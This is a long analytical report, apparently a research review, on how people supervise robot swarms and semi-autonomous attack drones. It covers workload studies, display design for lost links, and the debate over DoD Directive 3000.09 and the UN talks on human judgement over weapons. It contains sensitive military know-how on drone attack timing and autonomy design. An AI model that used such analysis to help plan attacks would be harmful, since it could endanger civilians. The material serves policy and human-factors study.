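DARPA's OFFSET programme gave teams much larger groups, of up to 250 small air and ground robots, for missions in mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied two people who took turns as "swarm commander" at the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander stood in a room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town.

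Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates over 12 shifts, 377 were above the threshold for overload:

share of overload = 377 ÷ 12,181 = 3.1%

The overload was concentrated in a few periods. Important visitors watched the start of one shift, and the commander hurried to get as many vehicles moving as possible. During those 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates showed overload. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, long enough for a dozen of the 20-second attack approaches. It happened on a day when the radio network kept failing and the team was restarting its software with 30 virtual vehicles, and the number of robots wasn't the cause.

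The 3.1% probably leaves out some overload. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average from a model of a different task for visual workload. The data therefore could not show when a commander had too much to look at, even though looking was a large part of the job. On the other hand, stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. The commanders' own ratings, taken about every ten minutes, were usually lower than the estimates, but distraction prevented one rating that was due during a busy period.

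The team wrote a plan before each mission, and the commander chose when to start each phase. The commander then gave orders such as "survey this building", sent robots to follow up what others had found, and moved or recalled robots that had got stuck. Software normally chose which robots would carry out an order, and the robots planned their own routes, so the commander did not make a separate set of decisions for each of the hundred robots.

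The job required little judgment about targets. Printed codes around the town stood for hostile people, civilians, bombs and other objects, and the robots identified each one by reading its code and looking up the meaning. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the robots often lost contact. Adams and colleagues accept that less certain recognition might raise the commander's workload.

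Other people did much of the remaining work, including changing batteries, watching for safety and telling the commander what was wanted. The figure of 100 can also mislead. In the shift with visitors, the commander used 103 different vehicles over two hours, including virtual ones that could not get stuck, and many fewer were moving at any one time. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on it for four years, so a newly trained soldier might do considerably worse.

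The commanders' accounts of their worst moments are at least as useful as the percentages. One commander felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles, because it might launch a real drone near the safety crew when the team wanted a virtual one. The commander then had to pick vehicles one at a time and had no attention left for the mission. At another point, the team kept giving orders while the positions on the display were at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind," the commander said. When automation of a lower layer fails, a person supervising a hundred robots has to do that layer's work for all of them.

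The exercise is strong evidence that one well-practised person can direct a large group through general orders, but it provides very little evidence about whether that person could catch a wrong target. Adams was more cautious outside the paper, calling the work a first step and not "a final solution that shows everything is OK" in a statement quoted in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*.

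Taranta and colleagues, from the other OFFSET team, report that one user controlled 174 real vehicles in the same exercise, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The count shows that the network and controls could handle that many vehicles, but it doesn't measure how quickly the user noticed problems or how often they chose badly.

### Drone crews in Ukraine and pilots in the cockpit

Drones flying together don't necessarily have a supervisor. About six Molniyas flew at Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and nobody could control any of them after launch. The Bumblebee attack in 2025 had two people for one drone. Neither case is evidence that one person can supervise several attack drones.

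Terminal guidance by itself would not change this much. Suppose a pilot needs 3 minutes to steer a drone to the area, find a target and lock it, and the drone then flies the last 50 seconds alone:

FO = 50/180 + 1 = 1.3

The pilot still can't run two drones properly. If software also flew the drones to the area and found possible targets, the pilot might need only 10 seconds to confirm each target, and the fan-out would rise to 50/10 + 1 = 6.

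But that fan-out of 6 counts the dive as time when the drone needs no attention. If the pilot is supposed to call off the attack when a bus arrives, someone has to watch the dive, so the neglect time during it is zero and the fan-out is 1. Anyone who claims that one person can control six attack drones should say whether someone has to watch the dives, because the software could be the same either way.

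A pilot who directs uncrewed aircraft from a cockpit has even less attention to give them, because the pilot's own aircraft comes first. In the original example, each uncrewed aircraft needs 20 seconds out of every 140. If flying and surviving leave the pilot 30% of that time, or 42 seconds, the pilot can supervise two aircraft instead of seven. This average again overstates how many the pilot can supervise, because a missile warning may take all of their attention just when the uncrewed aircraft need a decision.

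Cummings, Bruni and colleagues mention a demonstration by the British defence company QinetiQ in which someone aboard a fast jet controlled several self-organising drones. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, describes trials in DARPA's CODE programme in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, sometimes with neither communications nor GPS. It contrasts these trials with American civil rules, which allow a person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver.

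These demonstrations are evidence that a person can give a group of aircraft a task and that the aircraft can cooperate on it. The CODE trials with communications offline tested what the aircraft did by themselves, since a commander can't supervise them until the link returns. Testers could measure a pilot's performance by having an uncrewed aircraft request approval to fire while the pilot is evading a simulated missile, then recording how long the pilot took to answer and whether the pilot looked at the target first.

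## Designing displays and controls for interrupted supervision

After evading a missile, a pilot may look back at the display and find that one uncrewed aircraft has turned for home and another is waiting for approval to fire. An operator whose link returns after an outage has to catch up in the same way, but could not have sent orders during the outage even while watching closely. Displays and controls can help with both kinds of interruption, though much of that help has to be set up before the interruption.

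Suppose a drone is searching a valley road for military trucks. It carries one bomb, which it can drop only with the operator's consent, and its battery lasts an hour. The operator also supervises two other drones. The link to the first drone fails at 10:04 and comes back at 10:09.

### Before the link fails

The operator should be able to see on the map what a drone will do if it loses contact, including how far it will search and which way it will fly home. The operator also sets limits, such as requiring the drone to stay west of a river, start for home at 30% battery and get new approval before any attack.

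A new boundary takes effect only once the drone has received it. If the operator moves the boundary to keep the drone away from a village, and the link fails a second later, the drone may still have the old one. The map should mark the new boundary as unconfirmed until the drone has sent back a copy. Otherwise the operator may spend the whole outage believing that the village is off limits to the drone.

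A playbook lets operators give longer instructions quickly. Each play is a single command that starts a behaviour the designers have already defined, often for several vehicles. In IMPACT, a US military test control station for air, ground and sea vehicles, operators use plays to defend a simulated base. When an operator asks for air surveillance of a building, the software recommends a vehicle, plans a route around no-fly zones and later warns the operator if the vehicle will be late (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022, *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface for Unmanned Vehicle*).

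Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, report that this approach let one operator manage a dozen simulated vehicles effectively. In one experiment, eight people with military experience ran hour-long missions with 12 vehicles, using either IMPACT or a control station without plays. With IMPACT, they did better on several measures of mission performance and needed fewer mouse clicks. But the two stations also differed in other ways, so the plays may not explain all of the improvement. A separate sensor operator interpreted the pictures, so the experiment doesn't establish that one person could also judge targets for 12 vehicles.

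Plays suit a poor link because one short message can start a long task, but each play needs its own rule for an outage. Suppose three drones are watching three sides of a building and one loses contact. The other two can't tell whether it is still watching its side. If they move to cover that side, they may leave another unwatched for no reason. The operator should therefore know, before calling the play, whether it tells the remaining drones to move or stay.

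### Whether the person or the machine changes the level of autonomy

*Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, distinguishes two ways of changing how much the machine does during a mission. With adjustable autonomy, the operator makes the change, for instance by calling a play. With an adaptive system, software takes over functions when it detects an emergency or an overloaded operator, and hands them back when conditions return to normal. The operator agrees before the mission whose decision takes precedence.

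During an outage, only the drone can change its own behaviour, so it has to trigger any change itself. A machine trigger also makes sense for avoiding a collision.

Operator overload is a less reliable trigger for software to take over decisions. Some of the overload that Adams and colleagues recorded occurred while important visitors were watching the swarm commander, so software with the same threshold would have taken over partly because of the visitors. A manual switch avoids this problem but requires attention that an overloaded operator can't spare. The software could instead offer to take over a particular task, such as planning routes, and let the operator accept by pressing one key. An overloaded operator may accept any offer, so the software should offer to take over only tasks whose results are easy to undo.

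The display also has to show the current setting and what changed it. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to be ready had apparently forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. A drone operator could make a similar mistake after an outage. If steering returned to the joystick as soon as the link was restored, a drone in mid-turn would follow whatever position the stick was in. The drone should accept an abort command immediately but keep steering itself until the operator deliberately takes over.

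### While the link is down

Three minutes into the outage, the operator's display could separate the last data from the predictions like this:

| Item | Last data, at 10:04 | Display at 10:07 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | At the bridge, flying at 20 metres a second | Predicted 3.6 km further along its route |
| Battery | 60% | Predicted 55% |
| Truck | Parked at a farm | Unknown; it could be 2.7 km away at 15 metres a second |
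| New boundary | Sent at 10:03:59 | Unconfirmed |
| Abort key | Working | Unavailable |

A single "signal lost" light would leave the operator to work all this out. The display needs to show the age of each item separately because information goes out of date at different speeds. A three-minute-old photograph is still good evidence of where the bridge is, but the truck may have moved since. Ages also matter when the link is slow but still working, as the Fort Campbell swarm team found when it gave orders based on positions that were at least half a minute old.

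A predicted position needs a different symbol from a measured one, and the display should show the assumptions behind the prediction. If the drone is on its route and within 10% of its planned speed, it is somewhere on a 720-metre stretch. If the operator knows only that it can't fly faster than 20 metres a second, it could be anywhere in a circle covering about 41 square kilometres. If it crashed at 10:05, its predicted symbol will keep moving along the road.

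Prediction helped drivers in the truck experiments by Zheng and colleagues, but the delays lasted only a fraction of a second. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that prediction would help over several minutes, during which the drone may encounter wind, change its plan or hit a hill.

No display can restore control during the five minutes without a link, but it should show that the abort key is unavailable. If the key still clicks and lights up, the operator may think the attack is off, instead of radioing troops near the route or turning to the other two drones. The station could store an abort command and send it when the link returns, but by then the drone may be doing something else, so the command should name the action it cancels and expire when that action ends.

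### Ranking vehicles by urgency

While the first drone is out of contact, the other two may both need help. IMPACT has a task manager that places tasks in rows by priority. Frost and colleagues report that 24 people, after working with either a human or an autonomous teammate, rated its prioritisation 4.46 out of 5 but wanted to see each task's progress without opening it. The designers then added a bar under each task that fills as its steps are completed, and matched the colours of tasks and plays.

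Those ratings are good evidence of what users found inconvenient, but they don't measure whether the ranking led anyone to help the right vehicle first. The 2022 paper left testing of the new design to later research.

Ranking drones only by time remaining can put the wrong one first. Suppose the other two drones will attack unless the operator vetoes them. Drone 2 will release its bomb in 10 seconds and drone 3 in 20. The operator needs 10 seconds to judge a target, and a veto takes 1 second to arrive. If the operator starts with drone 2 because it has less time left, the veto will arrive a second too late. Drone 3 will have only 10 seconds left when the operator turns to it, so its veto will be late too.

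Starting with drone 3 would leave 9 seconds to spare, but drone 2 would attack without a check. It is better to call off drone 2's attack at once, without judging the target, and then check drone 3's target. If pressing the key takes 1 second, the operator has 8 seconds to spare for drone 3, and drone 2 can circle and repeat its request. A useful alert would therefore show whether there is time to judge the target or only time to call off the attack.

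By the same reasoning, the drone with no link shouldn't stay at the top of the list. It may be in the most trouble, but the operator can't send it anything. The display should keep it visible and alert the operator when contact returns.

### Cues the operator can feel

An operator concentrating on one drone's video may not notice an alert elsewhere on the screen. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested whether vibration could help. At Cranfield University, 18 postgraduate students and research staff monitored a simulated car or drone that steered itself. Up to three others then converged on it from about 50 metres away. Participants had camera views, a vest that vibrated in different places to indicate where each hazard was, or both. After each trial they rated their situation awareness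 and workload, and the averages were:

| Rating | Cameras only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

The awareness score adds people's ratings of their understanding and available attention, then subtracts their ratings of how demanding the situation was. For the car with both kinds of cue, the paper's text gives a score of 23.69, but its table gives 25.5, which matches the component ratings.

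Across the car and drone combined, awareness was significantly higher with the vest, with or without cameras, than with cameras alone. Workload did not differ significantly between the displays. This is weak evidence that the vest does not add to workload, because the researchers estimated that the study had only a 39% chance of detecting a workload difference as small as the one it observed.

These scores describe how aware people felt. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of the same questionnaire with a method that measured what operators knew. The questionnaire was more closely associated with operators' confidence than the other method was. Participants also reported the number, positions and order of the hazards, but the analysis covers only the ratings. They had unlimited time to answer, whereas a vehicle approaching at 15 metres a second covers 50 metres in 3.3 seconds.

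People wearing the vibrating vest with the screens switched off felt more aware than people watching the cameras. They may well have known better where the hazards were, because the simulation triggered each vibration in the right place. A real detector would miss some hazards and give false alarms. A vibration can't show whether a vehicle is a bus or a truck, and an arrow on the screen might have shown the direction just as well.

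Monitoring the drone was harder than monitoring the car, but the drone trials had 14 possible hazard positions instead of eight and a more complicated vibration code. The trials were also short and busy, so they can't show whether people would still respond to the vest after hours of quiet patrol.

A vest could still help draw an operator's attention to a neglected drone, but it would need a separate signal for a lost link. Without one, the vest would stop signaling when the drone stopped reporting hazards, and the operator could assume there were no hazards.

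### When the link returns

At 10:09 the drone has five minutes of records to send, and the link may not last. A short message gets through a slow link far sooner than a photograph, so it should come first, with the operator's remaining choices at the top:

1. Flying home; can resume the search if ordered before 10:11.
2. Turned back at 10:06 because a headwind was draining the battery.
3. Photographed one truck at 10:05; no attack.

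A chronological summary would put the truck first and the operator's choice last. If the drone were completing an attack approved before the outage, the top line would show the seconds left to call it off.

The photograph may be sharp enough to identify the truck, but it is at least four minutes old when it arrives, so it can't show who is standing beside the truck now. The operator should have to get a new picture before approving an attack, and the display could enforce this by blocking any approval based on the old one.

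A few time-stamped pictures on a map may also be easier to take in than five minutes of recorded video. Barnes and colleagues describe an Israeli simulation in which nine people with combat experience played ground commanders and exchanged annotated images with a drone operator. They found a combination of changing snapshots and fixed landmarks useful. The sample was small and a person stood in for the drone's software, but the format would suit a link that can't carry much video.

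### Showing the machine's plan and reasons

The headwind in the drone's message is a simple example of agent transparency, which US Army researchers divide into three levels. The first shows the machine's plan, the second adds its reasons, and the third adds the predicted outcome, sometimes with its uncertainty.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested these levels on a simplified version of IMPACT in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). According to Barnes and colleagues, participants chose between two plans in 24 scenarios, eight at each level. The software always preferred plan A, but other information supported plan A in only about 63% of the scenarios, so someone who accepted every recommendation would have been wrong in the rest.

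In one experiment, people accepted fewer bad recommendations and rejected fewer good ones when the display included reasons. Their workload and response time did not increase. They also trusted the software more when they saw the predicted outcome. Because people also got better at rejecting bad advice, the experiment does not support critics' worry that explanations produce unearned trust.

Showing uncertainty improved decisions in a follow-on experiment with the same kind of task, mainly by helping people reject wrong recommendations, but it didn't significantly raise their trust. It had no clear benefit in experiments with a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad.

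The Army's RoboLeader experiments provide better support for the critics. RoboLeader is software that supervises several robots and makes suggestions to a human operator. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles and decided whether to accept the software's suggested route changes. When they had information only about their current route, seeing the software's reasons made them less complacent. Adding ambiguous information made them more complacent again, and their performance fell.

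When people in a second experiment also had information about the suggested route, the software's reasons had little effect on complacency. Differences between individuals seemed to matter more. This suggests that giving operators independent facts to check a recommendation against may sometimes reduce complacency more than explaining the recommendation does.

Eye-tracking helps explain why both too little and too much information can cause problems. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) conclude that people who saw none of the agent's reasoning were probably complacent, while those who saw the most information were probably overwhelmed. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) also link added information to greater effort and more complacency. Both papers come from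 the same team and line of experiments, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Even when a display shows a report's age, it can be unclear how that age affected a recommendation. Suppose the drone recommends avoiding a road because of fog, and the display adds that the fog report is 40 minutes old. The operator can't tell whether the software has already allowed for the report's age. The message "Fog report 40 minutes old; recommendation assumes the fog is still there" is longer but gives the operator a specific assumption to check.

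Explanations also take time to read. More transparency in a collision-avoidance system for ships improved awareness without adding mental workload, but people took longer to understand the system's plans when the display included its reasoning. At four words a second, a 40-word explanation takes 10 seconds to read, more than the 8 seconds to spare in the earlier example of a drone 600 metres from its target. During an attack, the display should put the target picture and the deadline first and keep the longer explanation for later.

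Letting operators choose how much explanation they see may not solve this. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that transparency helped people use automation more accurately, but that letting them choose the amount brought no improvement over a fixed setting. Designers can therefore reasonably set the amount for each mission phase and test it with operators.

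In the IMPACT and RoboLeader experiments, participants judged a recommendation before anything happened. An operator at 10:09 also has to work out what a drone has already done, so the experiments are only indirect evidence for including short, specific reasons in a reconnection message.

### Orders and questions in ordinary language

After reading the summary, the operator may want to ask whether the truck was moving or tell the drone to go back and look. Language models can interpret and write ordinary text, which makes such exchanges much easier to build. Earlier speech systems give some idea of where these exchanges would help.

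Barnes and colleagues report that commercial speech software recognised 70–80% of commands to small robots when it had a limited vocabulary, and only 5% when the vocabulary was much larger. In the IMPACT experiment with 12 vehicles, the software got about 23% of words wrong even in commands it was designed to accept. If the errors were independent, a five-word command would come through intact only about a quarter of the time:

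0.77⁵ = 0.27

Errors tend to cluster, so the real share was probably higher. Still, operators used speech for only three of 388 plays. Two of the operators who used speech did not confirm the play promptly, and those plays took 14 minutes on average to complete. A display should make it obvious when an order is waiting for confirmation.

Yet the same operators chose speech for most of the questions they asked the software, such as which vehicle could reach a place fastest. Those error rates predate today's language models and are weak evidence of how those models would perform. The difference between questions and orders probably still matters, because an operator can check a wrong answer against the map, but a wrong order may send a drone over a village.

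Outages make ordinary language more ambiguous. If the operator says "go back to that truck" at 10:09, that could mean the one parked at the farm at 10:04 or the one photographed on the road at 10:05. The software should mark its chosen truck on the map, with the time it was last seen, and wait for the operator to confirm. If it only replies "Returning to the truck", it repeats the ambiguity, and the operator may well approve without knowing which truck it chose.

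A language model could also write the reconnection summary, but it might leave out something important or describe it wrongly. The deadline and the drone's current action should come directly from the drone's records. The model could then answer questions with a link to the relevant picture or log entry. Nguyen and colleagues found poorer reliance with a chat interface, and this problem could also arise here, although their participants were reviewing past alerts, not commanding vehicles.

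Researchers could test a language interface for commands by having operators send ambiguous orders just after an outage and counting how many wrong interpretations the operators approve. They should also compare how long operators take to give an order through the language interface and by clicking on a map, since clicking may be faster for someone already looking at the right place. The abort command should stay on a dedicated key, because the drone's link may be working when the language model is not.

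## What military rules require of human judgement

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires people to exercise judgement over the use of force, but mostly leaves open when they do so. It doesn't require that a person be able to stop every attack. The directive replaced a version from November 2012.

### How the directive sorts weapons

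The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and rank possible targets and guide the weapon in its final approach.

A drone is an autonomous weapon if its software picks the targets and attacks unless the operator objects, even when the link is perfect and the operator is attentive.

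An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of vehicle doesn't count as one. A drone would therefore still be semi-autonomous if the operator approved an attack on the convoy at the bridge and let the software pick a truck from it, but it would be autonomous if the operator approved attacks on any military truck in the valley.

The directive doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance through a wire. It therefore probably doesn't cover an attack drone that a pilot steers all the way to the target through a fibre-optic cable.

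### What "appropriate" judgement means

Every weapon the directive covers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define what level is appropriate. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 revision again left this out, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities.

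The US government said in 2018 that the term "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level of human judgement differs between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. That is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down incoming missiles can't wait as long for a person as a drone looking for trucks can. But a tester can't check whether a drone meets that standard without a record of who makes each decision.

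Other requirements are easier to check. The weapon must complete its attacks within limits on time, area and other conditions that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". Without a link it can't obtain input, so it has to stop. The control station must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system does. Testing must include realistic countermeasures, and the directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure.

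These rules do not guarantee that anyone can call off an attack. The department's AI principles, which the directive repeats, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. That does not cover a drone that bombs an approved truck just after a bus has pulled up beside it, because the drone is behaving as its designers intended.

### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

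Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials both before formal development and before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the department's head of research for the first and its head of acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. A weapon needs a new review if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or the expected countermeasures change substantially.

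Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Neither do operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against equipment such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if the military need is urgent. An article in War on the Rocks is therefore right that the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

The exemption for supervised weapons depends on their design, which must let the operator end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon that meets this requirement on a test range keeps its exemption even when jamming blocks every command to stop.

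### The missing sentence about lost communications

In 2012 the Department of Defense set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles. If communications were degraded or lost, the weapon could finish attacking a target that an authorised person had already selected, but it must not select and attack any other target.

The 2023 text doesn't contain that sentence. A Department of Defense official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", and the definitions preserve much of the old rule. A drone designed to pick a new target whenever its link fails has an autonomous mode and needs the senior review.

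The 2012 rule specified what the weapon must not do when the link fails, while the 2023 text defines failure by what designers intend. Suppose the tracking software loses a truck behind smoke and locks onto a bus. Under the 2012 rule, designers arguably had to prevent this. Under the 2023 text it is a failure, and designers must reduce the probability of failures to an acceptable level. The directive says this does not mean "never engaging targets". A buyer who prefers the older rule can write it into the contract.

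The 2012 definition, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, referred to a "human operator". The new definition also drops the word "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person.

The 2023 text still seems to be in force. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quoted it as the department's definition in November 2026, and US law requires the department to notify Congress of any change within 30 days.

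### Arguments about definitions, and a new command

People still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update. Lundgren and Wood object that the American definition is so broad that it includes landmines and decades-old missile interceptors. They would keep a broad base definition and add details for each kind of weapon, such as what it attacks. This is sensible for someone arranging supervision, because the word "autonomous" doesn't distinguish a weapon that waits for a radar signal from one that hunts for trucks near a town.

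A definition of autonomy can also be too narrow. British doctrine in 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", and stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood think the definition was designed to make that statement possible. A drone can find and bomb trucks by itself without understanding anyone's intent, so it could have fallen outside the definition.

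The organisation that applies these rules may change too. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the US military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating it requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary is expected to delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

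Under Directive 3000.09, the armed services develop weapons, test them and certify that operators have the right training. Combatant commanders must then use the weapons in line with that testing and training. The new command is meant to have "service-like authorities", so it might do both jobs, as US Special Operations Command already does. If it did, much of the checking would fall to an organisation whose approved mission is to build unmanned forces rapidly. The memo also sets a deadline for guidance on career fields in robotics. That could help supervision if it keeps operators in the job long enough to become good at it, which the Army failed to do with its Patriot crews.

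### What states have agreed at the United Nations

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Much of the early debate concerned "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues point out that the convention's expert group has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That phrase appears in the group's working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025).

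The newer phrase combines "judgement", the American directive's word, with "control", and lets the required amount vary with the situation. Some delegates seem to have treated the two phrases as near equivalents. Reaching Critical Will, which reports on disarmament meetings, records one delegation's view that states should prohibit any system that doesn't allow for one or the other.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, the report no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These matter for supervision because a commander who sets limits before launch has to predict what the weapon will do within them. Some of the idea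 survived in a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, as the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described it.

Governments then explained the agreed words very differently. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate said humans "must always remain in control". Russia's delegate also called human control important, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The title of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises the question of whether the group's definition is "Consensus Without Agreement",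 which applies equally to the passage on control.

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states accepted the group's draft as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, a majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

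Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft changed on the last night of the conference. At about two in the morning on 21 November, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

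The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will then decide whether it is binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The Swiss presidency called this outcome a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted it. The ICRC still uses the older phrase, for example in the title of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Three days after the conference, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (speech published by ICRC, 2026).

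The laws of war already bind drone operators and their commanders. A new treaty rule on supervising autonomous weapons is unlikely to come from this convention before the end of 2028.

### Being able to stop the attack

The argument for requiring a person who can intervene during an attack is that circumstances can change, or new facts can emerge, after the operator approves it. A bus may stop beside the targeted truck, soldiers may surrender, or someone may notice that the truck is an ambulance. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If nobody can see the target or communicate with the weapon, such facts can't become apparent to anyone able to act on them. Care taken before approval can't make up for this, because the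 approval may have been sound when the operator gave it.

The hardest objection to a strict rule that humans must be able to recall a weapon is that armies have long used weapons they can't recall, such as artillery shells. War on the Rocks adds that the phrase "in the loop" implies a continuous human oversight that even conventional weapons don't have. A strict rule would apparently ban artillery shells and let an enemy defeat any drone attack with a jammer.

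Supporters of a compulsory power to intervene can reply that a shell doesn't choose a target in flight and usually lands soon after someone fires it. A drone that flies for half an hour and then picks a truck has far more opportunity to go wrong. The rule could exempt shells by requiring the power to intervene only while a weapon still has a choice of targets, or when more than a set time separates the last human check from the attack. An army that accepts the rule will still lose some attacks to jamming unless it uses a cable or a better radio. Those losses seem acceptable near a town but much harder to justify at sea, in a desert or over a trench line with no civilians nearby.

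### Setting limits beforehand

A commander planning an attack may have hours, several sources of intelligence and a lawyer, while an operator with a veto may have 10 seconds and a blurred picture. If the purpose is good judgement, it makes sense to exercise it during planning, when people can judge best. The commander can limit the attack to an area with no civilian traffic, a narrow type of target and a short period, and these limits still hold when the communications link is lost. Asking the operator for a further decision would add little if the operator usually approves whatever the software proposes.

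The trouble is that a limit on a map doesn't keep anyone out. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the area at random, once an hour on average:

chance that at least one enters = 1 − e^(−rate × time)

| Time since a person last checked the area | Chance that a civilian vehicle has entered |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2% |
| 10 minutes | 15% |
| 30 minutes | 39% |
| 2 hours | 86% |

People who favour prior limits would answer that the table supports them, because a commander can lower the risk by shortening the time or choosing a quieter area, and the software will attack only some of the vehicles that enter. This is a good argument for a drone in its last minute of flight, but a much weaker one for a drone that circles for two hours. The calculation also depends on knowing the traffic rate, which may jump when people flee shelling.

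Directive 3000.09 ties its limits on area and time to what the commander and operator intend. A commander who intends a long search over a large area can comply, so other safeguards have to provide the restraint, mainly the laws of war and the reviewers' check on risks to non-targets. A numerical limit on the time since a human last looked would be easier to enforce.

### Commanding instead of controlling

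Hepworth and colleagues, who prefer the term "meaningful human command" to "meaningful human control", base it on mission command. In this practice, which goes back to the Prussian army, leaders state their intent, the result they want and the risk they accept, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Many Western forces work this way because a distant commander can't follow events closely enough to direct every move, and because communications fail in war, which leaves a drone in much the same position as a patrol.

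A patrol leader ordered to destroy some trucks understands why the commander wants them destroyed. If the trucks turn out to be carrying refugees, the leader can see that attacking them would defeat the purpose, can refuse, and can face trial for attacking anyway. A drone given a list of vehicle types to attack can do none of this. Describing the use of such a drone as "command" could make its search parameters sound like an order to someone with a conscience.

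Hepworth and colleagues mark several principles of mission command as "Yes and No" for machines. They follow Australian doctrine, under which trust depends on competence at the assigned task. A commander could treat a machine like a new recruit and give it only the tasks it has performed well in tests.

With today's cheap attack drones, this reply makes command close to setting limits beforehand, because the drone receives only an area, a time and a description. Command would differ more clearly from setting limits if software could reliably detect when an order no longer served its purpose. Even then, the commander would need a link to monitor and assess progress, one of the four functions of mission command that Hepworth and colleagues list.

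### Air defence as a precedent

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study how states use autonomous weapons, argue that automation in air defence has already weakened human control. As armed forces gave more of the work to software over decades, operators kept a formal role but understood less of what they were approving and had less time to question it. States accepted this without ever deciding to and, in Bode and Watts's view, set a low standard for adequate control that diplomats inherit when they debate new weapons.

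The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 fit this account well, since the crews had full authority to hold fire but few ways to check the software. Directive 3000.09 also exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review, so senior officials give less scrutiny to the category with the longest record of such problems.

Defenders of the exemption can argue that a missile may leave only seconds to react, and that everyone on the base may die if a person must approve every shot. This is a strong argument for automatic fire during a missile attack, but it does not justify automatic fire by a drone that searches for trucks, because the drone's commander can usually wait.

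### Finishing an attack after the link fails

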